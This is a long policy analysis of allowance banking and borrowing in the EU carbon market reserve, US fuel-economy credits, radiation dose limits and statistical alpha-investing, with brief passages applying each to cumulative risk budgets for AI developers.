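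The middle band prevents a sudden jump in the cut to auctions. Without it, the cut would go from zero to about 200 million allowances as soon as the surplus passed 833 million. At 1,096 million, both formulas give a cut of about 263 million. The surplus for 2025 fell in the middle band, so governments will auction 190 million fewer allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. A year earlier the surplus was 1,148 million, and the 24% rule cut auctions by 276 million.

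In the middle band, each extra allowance that companies save reduces the auctions by one. In the top band the effect is slower. If companies save 100 more allowances there, the auctions shrink by 24 in the first year, 18 in the second and 14 in the third, a total of 56. This works like decay, but it reduces the supply to the market as a whole, and the companies that saved the allowances keep all 100.

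The formula withholds the same number of allowances whether the surplus comes from a recession or from a year of costly investment in clean equipment.

### Cancellation and the reforms of 2026

The EU could originally have returned every allowance in the reserve to the market eventually. Since 2023 it has cancelled any allowances the reserve holds above a set level, which has been 400 million since 2024. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion allowances by the end of 2024, nearly three times the market's emissions in 2025. It cancelled another 270 million in January 2026.

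By the end of 2024 the EU had withheld 3.6 billion allowances, including the delayed auctions. This is far more than the surplus the reserve was meant to remove, which was 917 million because the Commission counts only the part of the 2012 bank above 833 million as excess. Yet the number of allowances in circulation had fallen by only about 600 million. If emissions had been the same without the reserve, the surplus would have grown by some 3 billion. Most of what the reserve absorbed was therefore new surplus, created because companies kept emitting less than the caps allowed.

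In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. It argued that the old surplus was gone and that governments would need a larger reserve to draw on from the mid-2030s, when the cap will be very tight. It also said that further cancellation would raise prices now and later. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* links the timing to EU leaders' concern about energy prices. Carbon Pulse's *Axing MSR ‘invalidation clause’ risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market* (2026) reports that Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, urged lawmakers to reject the plan, saying it would "neutralise" the reserve's main function.

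The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a compromise in October under which the EU would keep cancelling allowances in the reserve, but only those above 700 million. Parliament approved the text on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*, and the governments had already promised to accept it. The reserve should hold about 647 million allowances at the start of 2027. If the new threshold is in force by then, the EU will cancel none of them. Under the old threshold, it would have cancelled about 247 million.

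A second proposal, published in July 2026, would change the thresholds starting in 2028. ICAP, an international forum of governments that run carbon markets, gives the details in *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026).

| Allowances in circulation | Rule in 2026 | Proposed rule from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% | Withhold 12% |
| 947 to 1,096 million | Withhold the excess over 833 million | Withhold 12% |
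| 833 to 947 million | Withhold the excess over 833 million | Same |
| 400 to 833 million | No change to auctions | Same |
| 300 to 400 million | Release 100 million | Release the shortfall below 400 million |
| Below 300 million | Release 100 million | Same |

At the 2025 surplus, the proposed rule would withhold 123 million allowances instead of 190 million. From 2029, the thresholds would fall by 4% a year to keep pace with the shrinking market.

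The July proposal would also lower the cap more slowly after 2030. At the present rate the cap would reach zero around 2040, which the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) describes as more than EU climate law requires. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A* that WWF and other analysts expect about 2 billion tonnes of extra emissions. Sandbag, a think tank that has long criticised the surplus, estimates in *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) that the whole package would add 1.9 billion allowances by 2040.

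Sandbag also starts from a larger surplus than the Commission does. It counts 1.9 billion spare allowances at the start of 2026, 1.7 times a year's emissions, because it includes the 400 million in the reserve and others that governments have set aside, mostly for new factories. If emissions fall as the EU intends, Sandbag expects the surplus to reach 5.6 times a year's emissions by 2040. If they fall more slowly, it would still be 1.7 times in 2040. How much the proposal would loosen the market therefore depends mostly on a forecast of emissions, as the caps did before 2008.

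### Whether the reserve broke a promise to savers

The EU cancelled allowances that governments had not yet sold, but never those that companies had banked. Each banked allowance still covers a full tonne of emissions. The American regulator, by contrast, barred banked sulphur dioxide allowances from its new markets.

Companies that had saved allowances did well, while those that still had to buy them paid more. The price on 17 July 2026 was €79.11, according to S&P Global, at least eight times its level when the EU agreed on the reserve. The reserve was only one reason for the rise, since the EU had also made the cap fall faster. A steelworks that shut a furnace for lack of orders in 2009 and kept its spare allowances gained as much on each one as a company that had paid to cut its emissions.

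Those buyers have the better claim that the EU broke a promise. They had planned around a published cap, which the EU then reduced by an amount nobody could know in advance, because it depended on how much all the other companies saved. The Commission answers that the reserve restored confidence in a market whose price had been too low to encourage investment. That is a strong argument for some correction in the 2010s, but a weaker defence of a formula that went on to cancel several times the original excess.

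The 2026 reforms instead put savers at risk. A company that cut its emissions early because it expected allowances to become scarce loses money if the EU makes them plentiful. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026) reports that the price fell by 29% over three months in early 2026, and that the EU's financial markets regulator attributes the unusually large price swings of that period partly to differing expectations about future rules. The reserve was created to remove a surplus, but Mondaq's *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve* describes it as now also serving industrial competitiveness and energy security. Savers therefore have to guess which of these aims will matter most to the EU in later years.

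An AI developer could also bank unused allowances it had done nothing to earn. It might run short of chips or customers, or the regulator might have set the ceilings expecting dangerous models to arrive sooner than they did. The developer would still regard the allowances as its own, and its accounts would look the same as those of a developer that had spent heavily on safety.

The regulator could copy the EU by leaving banked allowances in place and lowering later ceilings by the amount banked. This worked in Europe because governments still had hundreds of millions of allowances to auction each year. When risk ceilings fall quickly, there is much less left to cut. In the example of halving ceilings, the developer has banked 1.05% after three years, while all the later ceilings together come to 0.25%. Even if the regulator cut all of them to zero, it would still have to cancel 0.8% from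 the bank to offset the rest.

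## Credits and carry-back plans in US fuel-economy rules

American carmakers, unlike the power companies in the sulphur dioxide market, can borrow from later years. The Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards, which Congress created in 1975 after an oil crisis, set the average miles per gallon (mpg) that a carmaker's new vehicles must reach. A carmaker that beats the standard earns credits, which it can save for later years or use to cover an earlier shortfall. In 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing the standard to zero, and in 2026 the government lowered the standard itself, so carmakers that had borrowed owed much less.

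### How carmakers earn credits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standards, and EPA calculates each carmaker's average fuel economy from vehicle tests. NHTSA judges three fleets separately: cars built in the United States, imported cars, and light trucks, which include pickups and many sport utility vehicles. Larger vehicles have lower targets, so a carmaker's standard depends on the sizes of the vehicles it builds.

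NHTSA (2025) gives the formula for credits in a proposal to rewrite the rules. The formula multiplies the gap between the fleet's average and its standard, in mpg, by ten and by the number of vehicles. One credit therefore represents one vehicle that beats the standard by a tenth of an mpg. If the fleet misses the standard, the same formula gives its shortfall.

Under the 1975 law, carmakers could carry credits up to three model years forward or back, according to ICCT's *Credit Trading in the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standard*, a briefing by a clean-transport research group. Congress later extended the forward limit to five years, so a credit earned on 2025 models can now cover a shortfall in any model year from 2022 to 2030. A 2007 law also let carmakers sell credits to each other and move them between their own fleets.

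NHTSA records the fleet and year in which a carmaker earned each credit and automatically deletes credits that expire, according to the regulations as published on the legal website FindLaw in January 2025. A carmaker cannot delay a credit's expiry by moving it to another fleet. But it can use its credits in any order, as the agency told Toyota in *Toyota CAFE credit transfer banking* (2011), so it can use the oldest first.

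Because credits expire, a carmaker with old ones has a reason to let its cars' fuel economy fall. A carmaker with a fleet of 500,000 cars and 2 million credits in their last year can miss the standard by 0.4 mpg without a penalty. Owners of north-eastern power plants had a similar reason to use up their expiring nitrogen oxide allowances.

### A carry-back plan from start to finish

Suppose a carmaker sells 500,000 American-built cars in one model year. They average 39 mpg against a standard of 40, so the carmaker is 5 million credits short. At $14 a credit, the rate for 2019 to 2021 models, the fine would be $70 million.

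The carmaker has until 1 May after the model year ends to send its final figures to EPA, which issues its report between April and October. NHTSA then notifies the carmaker of any shortfall. The carmaker has 60 days to pay the fine or submit a plan for covering the shortfall with credits that it has, will buy or expects to earn. A plan that relies on future credits is called a carry-back plan. Because the notice arrives late, the first of the three years in which the carmaker can earn those credits is often nearly over before it files its plan.

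The carmaker in the example has no saved credits, so it promises to beat the next three standards, which rise by 1 mpg a year, with the same number of cars.

| Model year | Standard (mpg) | Fleet average (mpg) | Credits | Lifetime fuel use compared with meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | −5 million | +62.6 million gallons |
| 2 | 41 | 41.2 | +1 million | −11.6 million gallons |
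| 3 | 42 | 42.4 | +2 million | −21.9 million gallons |
| 4 | 43 | 43.4 | +2 million | −20.9 million gallons |
| Total | | | 0 | +8.2 million gallons |

NHTSA approves such a plan unless the credits are unavailable or the carmaker is unlikely to earn enough of them. The agency therefore has to judge a forecast of what the carmaker will build and sell over the next few years.

FindLaw's *Treatment of carryback credits*, which reproduces the rule on carry-back plans, describes the use of future credits as a deferral of penalties. NHTSA waits to collect the fine until the dates in the plan. If the carmaker earns the credits by then, it never pays. It also owes no interest, unlike longer-term borrowers under the Waxman-Markey climate bill. At 5% interest, putting off a $70 million fine for three years is worth about $9.5 million, even if the carmaker ends up paying in full.

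A carmaker can miss its plan just by selling fewer cars than expected. If the carmaker in the example sold 400,000 cars a year instead of 500,000 during the repayment years, the same fuel-economy averages would earn it only 4 million credits, leaving it 1 million short. NHTSA would then begin proceedings that could lead to a $14 million fine. Credits earned after the third year would not count.

If NHTSA rejects the plan and the carmaker has no acceptable replacement, it must pay the fine straight away. But if it earns or buys enough credits within the next three years, NHTSA repays the money. The carmaker can therefore borrow even without an approved plan, if it can afford to leave $70 million with the government as a deposit.

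### Limits on bought credits

An extra mile per gallon saves more fuel in an inefficient car than in an efficient one. NHTSA assumes that a car travels about 195,000 miles in its lifetime. Raising its fuel economy from 39 to 40 mpg therefore saves about 125 gallons, while raising it from 48 to 50 mpg saves about 81 gallons per mpg. If carmakers could trade credits one for one, a company with efficient cars could sell credits that represented less fuel saved than the buyer's shortfall wasted.

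Congress required trades to preserve total oil savings, so NHTSA applies an adjustment factor. The fuel saved by a credit is proportional to the vehicle's lifetime mileage divided by the product of the fleet's standard and its actual average. The factor is the fuel lost for each credit of the buyer's shortfall, divided by the fuel saved by each credit the seller earned. If the seller's cars averaged 50 mpg against a standard of 48, and the buyer's averaged 39 against 40, the factor is

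(50 × 48) / (39 × 40) = 1.54.

The buyer would need about 7.7 million credits to cover its shortfall of 5 million. If the trade were between cars and light trucks, the factor would also reflect their different lifetime mileages.

NHTSA applies the same adjustment when a carmaker moves credits between its own fleets, but not when it carries credits forward or back within one fleet. As standards rise, each credit represents less fuel, so even if a carmaker repays every credit it borrowed, its cars use more extra fuel in the deficit year than they save later. In the example, the first year's cars use 62.6 million gallons more than if they had met the standard, and the next three years' cars save 54.4 million, leaving about 13% of the extra fuel never made up.

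Cars built in the United States must also reach a minimum average that carmakers cannot meet with credits bought from others or transferred from their other fleets. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) calls this minimum an "anti-backsliding" standard. If the minimum in the example were 39.5 mpg, the carmaker could buy credits to cover the gap between 39.5 and 40, but it would need 2.5 million credits earned by its American-built cars to get from 39 to 39.5. It could still borrow these credits, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allowed a carry-back plan from the same fleet.

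The same regulations barred carmakers from selling credits they had not yet earned. If NHTSA found that it had awarded credits because of error or fraud, it could cancel them, and any buyer had to return the same or equivalent credits.

### How carmakers have used the rules

NHTSA periodically publishes each company's credit holdings but not its individual transactions, so borrowing is hard to study from outside. Purchases and fines are better documented. NHTSA says makers of petrol cars have increasingly bought credits from makers of electric cars, and The Straits Times' *US finalises new lower fuel economy standards in boost for petrol-powered vehicles* describes these sales as a significant source of income for Tesla and Rivian.

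Some carmakers paid fines instead. General Motors paid $128 million for its 2016 and 2017 models, and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $235 million for its 2018 and 2019 models. The penalty for failing to carry out a carry-back plan was therefore a credible threat, at least until 2025.

NHTSA argues that many credits for electric cars did not represent real savings, because a multiplier in the rules gave these cars artificially high fuel-economy figures. The provisions on error and fraud do not cover this problem, which comes from how the rules count fuel savings. Carmakers that bought these credits paid for them after the government had told them the credits would count.

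An AI regulator could face the same problem if it changed how it estimated risk after a developer had banked allowance under the old method. It would have to decide whether to cancel allowance that the developer had calculated in good faith.

### The fine drops to zero

In June 2025 NHTSA said that the previous administration's standards had no clear basis in law. Its interpretive rule (2025) stated that it would enforce existing standards according to its new reading of the law until it could replace them. The following month, Congress set the civil penalty for missing a CAFE standard to zero in a large tax and spending law. NHTSA then told carmakers that it would not fine them for their 2022, 2023 or 2024 models.

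Particle News' *Trump Administration Eliminates Retroactive CAFE Fines for 2022–2024 Model Years* puts the industry's saving at about $200 million. Penalties for those years were at least $15 a credit, so that saving would correspond to a shortfall of at most about 13 million credits, less than three times the debt of the single fleet in the example. If the figure is about right, carmakers were covering most of their shortfalls with credits, or expected to.

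Congress removed the fine before carmakers had to make up the last of the credits they had borrowed. A carmaker that fell short on its 2022 models could cover the shortfall with credits from models up to 2025, and EPA would not finish calculating those credits until 2026.

The law firm Gibson Dunn's *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* describes the removal of fines as "effectively eliminating the value of credits". Carmakers had bought or saved credits to avoid fines, so once the fines were gone, they had little reason to pay for credits.

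### Lower standards for cars already sold

In December 2025 NHTSA proposed much weaker standards, with an industry average of about 34.5 mpg for 2031 models. It also proposed ending trading between carmakers and deleting the paragraphs that describe a carry-back plan as a deferred fine. Carmakers could still carry credits forward and back, because the law Congress passed allows it.

The final rule, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), took effect on 30 November 2026. It sets the 2031 requirement at about 34.9 mpg, down from 49.3 under the old standards. Carmakers cannot trade credits earned on 2028 or later models, but they can use credits from earlier models for up to five years. AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026) reports that a California-led coalition of 26 states, counties and cities has sued to overturn the rule, as have environmental and consumer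 groups.

The rule also changes the standards for 2022 to 2026 models, many of which are already on the road. NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Model Years 2024–2026* (2022) had raised requirements by 8% a year for 2024 and 2025 and by 10% for 2026. The new standards for passenger cars start from a new 2022 level and rise by 0.9% a year until 2029.

A retroactive change of this kind can turn a credit shortfall into a surplus. If NHTSA lowered the first-year standard in the example from 40 mpg to 38, the carmaker's average of 39 would put it 5 million credits ahead instead of 5 million behind. A competitor that had spent money to reach exactly 40 would be 10 million credits ahead, but the credits would be of little use while there was no fine and hardly anyone needed to buy them. Neither company would owe anything, even though only the competitor had paid to improve its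 cars.

Past shortfalls also become easier to make up. Environmental groups cited by The Straits Times put average fuel economy at 15 km per litre in 2024, or about 35 mpg, which is roughly what the rule requires in 2031. A typical carmaker could therefore keep selling the same cars and stay close to the standard, while a slightly better one would earn credits every year. It could use these credits to make up old shortfalls without saving any more fuel.

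Under the new rule, NHTSA will also count many crossovers, minivans and sport utility vehicles as cars instead of light trucks from 2030. A carmaker that saved light-truck credits for these models will have to transfer those credits to its car fleet, where transferred credits can raise the average by no more than 2 mpg.

### What remains of the duty to repay

National Law Review points out that the standards still determine whether a carmaker complies and how many credits it earns. A later Congress could restore the fine, and a later government could raise the standards, so a cautious carmaker might keep its credits as insurance. Old debts are less likely to matter again, because Congress would probably apply a restored fine only to new models.

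No other federal limit would force a borrower to make up its shortfall either. EPA used to limit greenhouse gas emissions from cars, which depend mostly on how much fuel the cars burn, but it repealed those limits in February 2026.

Borrowers' debts were too small to explain why the government weakened the rules, even if they gave borrowers some incentive to lobby for it. NHTSA estimates that the new standards will cut compliance costs by about $1,289 per vehicle, or roughly $19 billion a year at about 15 million new vehicles annually. That is nearly a hundred times the estimated total of the cancelled fines. The government weakened the rules to make petrol cars cheaper, and as a side effect the debts stopped being binding.

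A regulator can check a borrower's plan carefully and still never collect the debt, because the government may change the whole policy before repayment is due. A short repayment period offers some protection, but for carmakers that fell short in 2022, three years was long enough for the policy to change. AI developers could expect similar changes, and a developer's debt of borrowed risk would be harder to collect than a fine.

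A deposit would be harder for Congress to cancel than a future fine. If the carmaker in the example had paid $70 million at the start and recovered $14 for each credit it earned, Congress would have had to vote to return the money rather than just set future fines to zero. The deposit would also have given the carmaker a reason to repay even if it expected weaker rules. But if the carmaker had chosen to forfeit the deposit, the extra fuel it burned would not have been offset.

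## Radiation workers' lifetime dose formula

Until the early 1990s, American rules let radiation workers save unused dose allowances over a whole career. A saved dose allowance is closer to saved risk than a sulphur allowance or a fuel-economy credit is, because regulators treat a dose of radiation as a probability of cancer. Under the linear no-threshold model, they assume that every unit of dose adds the same small chance of cancer later in life, and that even the smallest dose adds some risk.

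American rules measure dose in rem, while most other countries use the millisievert (mSv). One rem is 10 mSv, and natural sources give most of the body about a tenth of a rem a year. Most national rules follow the advice of an expert body, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Its *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) put a worker's risk of fatal cancer at 4% per 1,000 mSv, or 0.04% per rem. At that rate, a worker who received 5 rem in a year would have a 0.2% chance of dying from a cancer caused by that dose.

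### How the dose bank worked

The Atomic Energy Commission issued the formula in the late 1950s as part of its radiation standards, which its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), inherited. It limited a worker's total dose at work by age N to 5(N − 18) rem, so the limit rose by 5 rem each year and any unused allowance carried over. In the Federal Register (1991), the NRC called this reserve a "dose bank" and said that employers could draw on it at up to 3 rem a quarter, or 12 rem a year.

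For example, a worker aged 30 could have a total dose of 60 rem. If the worker's recorded dose was 20 rem, 40 rem remained in the bank. An employer that used the bank as fast as the rule allowed could have given the worker 12 rem a year for five years.

| Age | Permitted total (rem) | Dose that year | Total received | Bank at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 12 | 32 | 28 |
| 31 | 65 | 12 | 44 | 21 |
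| 32 | 70 | 12 | 56 | 14 |
| 33 | 75 | 12 | 68 | 7 |
| 34 | 80 | 12 | 80 | 0 |

The worker would receive 60 rem in those five years, which adds about 2.4 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer. Under a plain limit of 5 rem a year, the worker would receive at most 25 rem, which adds 1 point.

Employers needed records to show that a worker's allowance was unused. If an employer had no record for some period, it had to assume that the worker had received the limit, so the period added nothing to the bank. Some commenters on the NRC's plans to revise the rules objected that these "fictitious" doses would inflate workers' records and make radiation look less harmful in studies comparing doses with cancers.

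The NRC agreed in 1991 that employers should leave such gaps blank, but it told them to subtract 1.25 rem from a new worker's limit for each quarter of the current year without a record, as it explains in the Federal Register. An AI regulator could borrow the older presumption and treat a developer as having used its whole ceiling in any year for which the developer cannot support its risk estimate.

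### Why the ICRP dropped the formula

The ICRP had also recommended an age-related formula, which it withdrew in its *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977). The withdrawal is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about how quickly workers may accumulate dose. The ICRP had previously advised that no single dose should exceed half the annual limit. It now thought an annual limit of 50 mSv was enough for most workers, without any further restriction on pace, and "in consequence" it no longer recommended the formula.

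Under the linear model, risk depends only on total dose, so 50 mSv in one day is no worse than 50 mSv spread over twelve months. This explains why the ICRP stopped limiting how quickly workers could receive their dose within a year. But it does not explain why workers should lose their unused allowance at the end of the year, since 100 mSv in one year and none in the next would be no worse than 50 mSv in each.

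The ICRP's defence of the 50 mSv limit gives a better reason. It compared radiation work with industries known for their safety, where work kills at most about 1 in 10,000 people a year. Large groups of radiation workers typically averaged about 5 mSv a year, a tenth of the limit. On the risk estimates of the time, that meant a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 20,000. Someone who received the full 50 mSv faced a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the maximum for the safe industries.

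The limit was therefore acceptable largely because few workers came near it. The ICRP warned that the average risk could rise substantially if employers planned their work so that many people received close to the limit. A dose bank makes such planning easier, because it keeps the unused nine-tenths available for later. The ICRP did not make this argument against the formula, but the argument follows from its case for the limit.

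### The repeal in the United States

The NRC was already planning to delete the formula in about 1979. In a letter released in 2024 as *Responds to 790425 ltr re deletion of long-standing 5(N-18) dose-averaging formula*, it described the change as part of a broader effort to strengthen its standards. It published a full proposal in 1986, received more than 800 sets of comments, and issued the final rule in May 1991. Employers had until January 1993 to comply.

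Most of those who commented on the formula supported removing it. They said that employers had already kept doses below 5 rem a year for several years. In 1987, about 97% of workers in four of the industries with the highest potential exposure, including nuclear power, received less than 2 rem. Hardly any workers needed to use saved allowance, so removing the formula had little effect on employers. AI developers that were saving allowance for a more capable system would probably object more strongly to losing it.

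One commenter objected that the new rules would permit a higher lifetime dose than the old ones. Under the old formula, someone who worked from 18 to 65 could receive 5 × 47 = 235 rem. The new limit of 5 rem a year gave the same total, but the NRC was also allowing up to 25 rem in special cases, which raised it to 260 rem.

The NRC replied that this calculation was too simple because it assumed a worker would receive the maximum dose in every year of a career. Doses vary from year to year, and under an annual limit a low year can no longer offset a high one. Suppose a worker's dose would alternate between 2 rem and 8 rem. The old formula allowed this indefinitely, at an average of 5 rem a year. The new limit would cut the 8 to 5, lowering the average to 3.5. Although the commenter was right about the highest dose the rules allowed, the NRC was probably right about the doses workers would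 receive.

Other commenters wanted a cap on lifetime dose. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a cap of 100 rem in 1981 and then withdrawn it. In 1987 the ICRP's American counterpart, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, suggested that a worker's lifetime dose in rem should not exceed the worker's age. Under that limit, a 30-year-old could have received 30 rem in total, half of what the formula allowed.

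The NRC refused to set a lifetime cap. It argued that the annual limit already restricted lifetime dose in practice, and that a worker who reached a cap early might be unable to find another job in the same trade. A company that used up its cumulative AI risk budget early would have the same problem.

### Planned special exposures

When the ICRP dropped the formula, it kept a narrow exception, called planned special exposures, for jobs that a few workers could not do within the annual limit. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one such event and up to five times the limit in a lifetime, but only if other ways of doing the job were unavailable or impracticable.

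The NRC adopted the same lifetime total, 25 rem, but allowed only 5 rem in any one year. Added to the ordinary limit, this let a worker receive 10 rem in a year, compared with 15 under the ICRP's version. The NRC thought it better to spread dose more evenly over a lifetime, though it acknowledged that 10 rem was roughly equivalent to the 12 that the old formula had allowed.

A special allowance of this kind differs from a bank because workers cannot add to it through years of low doses. Every worker starts with the same 25 rem. Accidents can reduce it, since the NRC turned down a request to leave emergency doses out of the count.

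An employer also cannot reclassify a planned special exposure as an ordinary dose afterward. Suppose a worker has already received 1 rem in a year and then receives 2 rem during a planned special exposure. The total of 3 rem is within the ordinary limit, but the worker's special allowance still falls from 25 rem to 23. The NRC reasoned that if employers could reclassify such doses as ordinary, they would have "nothing to lose" by declaring jobs special. It also required employers to report each use of the special allowance to the worker and to the NRC within 30 days.

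The NRC's 1986 proposal would have created a worse incentive. It would have let a worker who had exceeded the annual limit receive another 1 rem per quarter, so that they would not lose their job because of an accident early in the year. Commenters noticed that someone at 4.9 rem could receive only another 0.1 rem that year, while someone at 5.1 rem could receive several more rem. A worker close to the limit would then have had a reason to exceed it on purpose. The NRC deleted the provision and suggested planned special exposures for such cases.

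### A limit averaged over five years

In June 1990, shortly before the NRC finished its rule, the ICRP announced that it would cut its dose limit for workers. New studies, especially of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, had raised the estimated risk of cancer per unit of dose. The new limit was 20 mSv (2 rem) a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The NRC went ahead with 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, saying that most workers were already below 2 rem and that it would consider further cuts later.

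Averaging over five years is a limited form of banking and borrowing. A worker can receive up to 100 mSv in five years, so one who receives 50 mSv in a single year may be using allowance left over from earlier years or borrowing from later ones.

| Year | Worker who saves (mSv) | Worker who borrows (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
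| Total | 100 | 100 |

One worker leaves 30 mSv unused over the first three years and adds it to the 20 mSv allowance for year four. Another uses 30 mSv of later years' allowance in year one and offsets this by receiving 10 mSv less than the 20 mSv average in each of the last three years. Any dose left unused at the end of the five years lapses.

The ICRP's single-year maximum of 50 mSv was 2.5 times its average limit. The old American formula had nearly the same ratio, allowing 12 rem in a year in which a worker earned 5. The ICRP's system was much stricter because the average was lower and savings could not last more than five years. A 30-year-old with 40 unused rem had saved eight years' worth of dose under the old formula, while a worker under the ICRP's system could never save more than four.

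| Rule | Most in one year (rem) | Most in five years, from age 30 with 20 rem recorded | Most from age 18 to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old American formula | 12 | 60 | 235 |
| ICRP, 1977, with special exposures | 15 | 50 | 260 |
| NRC, 1991, with special exposures | 10 | 50 | 260 |
| ICRP, 1990 | 5 | 10 | about 94 |

How well the five-year limit prevents bursts depends on how a regulator counts the years. If it uses fixed five-year blocks, a worker can receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years. If it limits every run of five consecutive years to 100 mSv, a worker who receives 50 mSv in each of two consecutive years can receive no more for the next three.

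Repayment is easier to enforce here than it was for carmakers, because a worker who has received 100 mSv in two years is barred from radiation work for the next three. But the burden falls mostly on the worker, who has to find a different kind of job, while the employer that benefited can hire someone else.

The NRC's rules for radioactive material that workers inhale or swallow address a less obvious kind of borrowing. Some of this material, such as plutonium, stays in the body and gives off radiation for decades. If employers had to count only the dose received each year, one employer could let a worker take in material that would use up part of the worker's allowance for many years. The NRC considered this unfair to the worker and to later employers. Its 1991 rule therefore counts the whole dose expected over the next 50 years in the year the worker takes in the material.

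An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, creates a comparable long-term risk because it cannot recall the copies. A regulator could count the expected risk from all later years toward the year of release. Otherwise, that risk would use up part of the developer's ceiling in each later year.

When the ICRP reviewed its system again in 2007, it kept the dose limits and noted that most national regulations were based on its 1990 recommendations.

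### How a radiation dose differs from catastrophic AI risk

Workers can wear dosimeters, which record radiation from outside the body, so the size of a bank rests mostly on measurements. The risk per unit of dose is much less certain. The NRC put the ICRP's 1977 estimate at 0.0125% per rem for fatal cancer, but by 1990 the US National Academy of Sciences' figures implied about 0.04% for workers. The same 40 rem bank would therefore have meant a 0.5% risk in 1977 and about a 1.6% risk in 1990.

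A regulator that recorded workers' saved allowances in rem would have let workers take on three times the risk it intended. If it had recorded the allowances in units of risk, a worker with 0.5% saved could have used only 12.5 rem by 1990. An AI regulator could record saved allowances only in units of risk.

The linear model, under which a burst of dose is no worse than the same dose spread out, is an approximation. The ICRP's 1977 text notes that many experimental effects follow the formula

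E = aD + bD²,

where E is the effect, D is the dose, and a and b are constants. The squared term makes large doses disproportionately harmful, but it generally dominates only above about 100 rem, delivered within minutes. At 12 rem a year, a worker is far below that level. Radiation resembles a pollutant whose harm depends on the total rather than the peak, at least at these doses.

Cancer risk therefore gives little reason for a single-year maximum. However, the ICRP wrote that a small breach of an annual limit usually matters more as a sign that an employer has lost control than for the extra dose. A maximum for an AI developer could provide a similar warning, but only for failures that showed up in the developer's risk estimates.

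The largest difference is who is harmed. A radiation worker who uses saved dose mostly risks their own health, in return for wages and after training about the danger. The ICRP and the NRC were much stricter about people who had not agreed to the risk. The 1991 rule limited members of the public to 0.1 rem a year, a fiftieth of the limit for workers, and the embryo or fetus of a worker who had declared her pregnancy to 0.5 rem over the whole pregnancy. In 1977 the ICRP excluded all women able to have children from planned special exposures, presumably for the same reason.

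A catastrophe caused by an AI system would mostly harm people who had neither agreed to the risk nor been paid for it. Radiation rules that let workers save or borrow dose are therefore a poor precedent for letting a developer do the same with risk to the public.

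## Saved error allowance in long series of statistical tests

Statisticians have worked out in detail what happens when someone saves an allowance for error and spends it later. The problem arises in organisations that test new ideas for years. A large web company may run tens of thousands of experiments a year, each comparing two versions of a page, and some apparent improvements will be due to chance.

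Each test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the new version makes no difference. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as striking as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is at or below a chosen threshold, the tester declares a discovery. At a threshold of 5%, a company that tries 1,000 useless changes should expect about 50 discoveries, all of them false.

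Testers therefore try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. The share counts as zero if there are no discoveries.

### A fixed total for all tests

The simplest rule works like a cumulative risk budget. The tester chooses thresholds that add up to 5%, which keeps the chance of making even one false discovery at or below 5%, however many tests follow. Statisticians call this alpha-spending, after the Greek letter for the error limit.

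The thresholds soon become too strict to be useful. If they halve each time, starting at 2.5%, the tenth is 0.005%, and only a very clear effect will pass. A slower decline helps only a little. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) applied several rules to 172,328 tests from a database of mice with single genes disabled. Alpha-spending found 795 effects, while a version of alpha-investing found 9,906. The number of false discoveries in each group is unknown.

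### How alpha-investing works

Foster and Stine (2008), in *α‐investing*, let the tester earn new allowance by making discoveries. The tester begins with an allowance W, which may be as large as the target rate α, here 5%. Before each test, the tester stakes an amount φ, which cannot exceed W. The threshold for that test is

φ / (1 + φ).

If the p-value is above the threshold, the tester loses the stake and W falls to W − φ. If there is a discovery, the tester gets the stake back and earns α, so W rises to W + α.

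The tester in this example stakes half of the allowance each time.

| Test | Allowance before | Stake | Threshold | p-value | Discovery | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 2.50% | 2.44% | 30% | No | 2.50% |
| 2 | 2.50% | 1.25% | 1.23% | 0.4% | Yes | 7.50% |
| 3 | 7.50% | 3.75% | 3.61% | 2% | Yes | 12.50% |
| 4 | 12.50% | 6.25% | 5.88% | 41% | No | 6.25% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 3.13% | 3.03% | 8% | No | 3.13% |
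| 6 | 3.13% | 1.56% | 1.54% | 2% | No | 1.56% |

Tests 3 and 6 have the same p-value, but only test 3 counts as a discovery, because the tester had more allowance at that point. The threshold in test 4 is even looser than the 5% that researchers commonly use for a single test.

In the terms used for pollution allowances, this is full banking without borrowing. The tester can keep unspent allowance indefinitely but can never stake more than they have.

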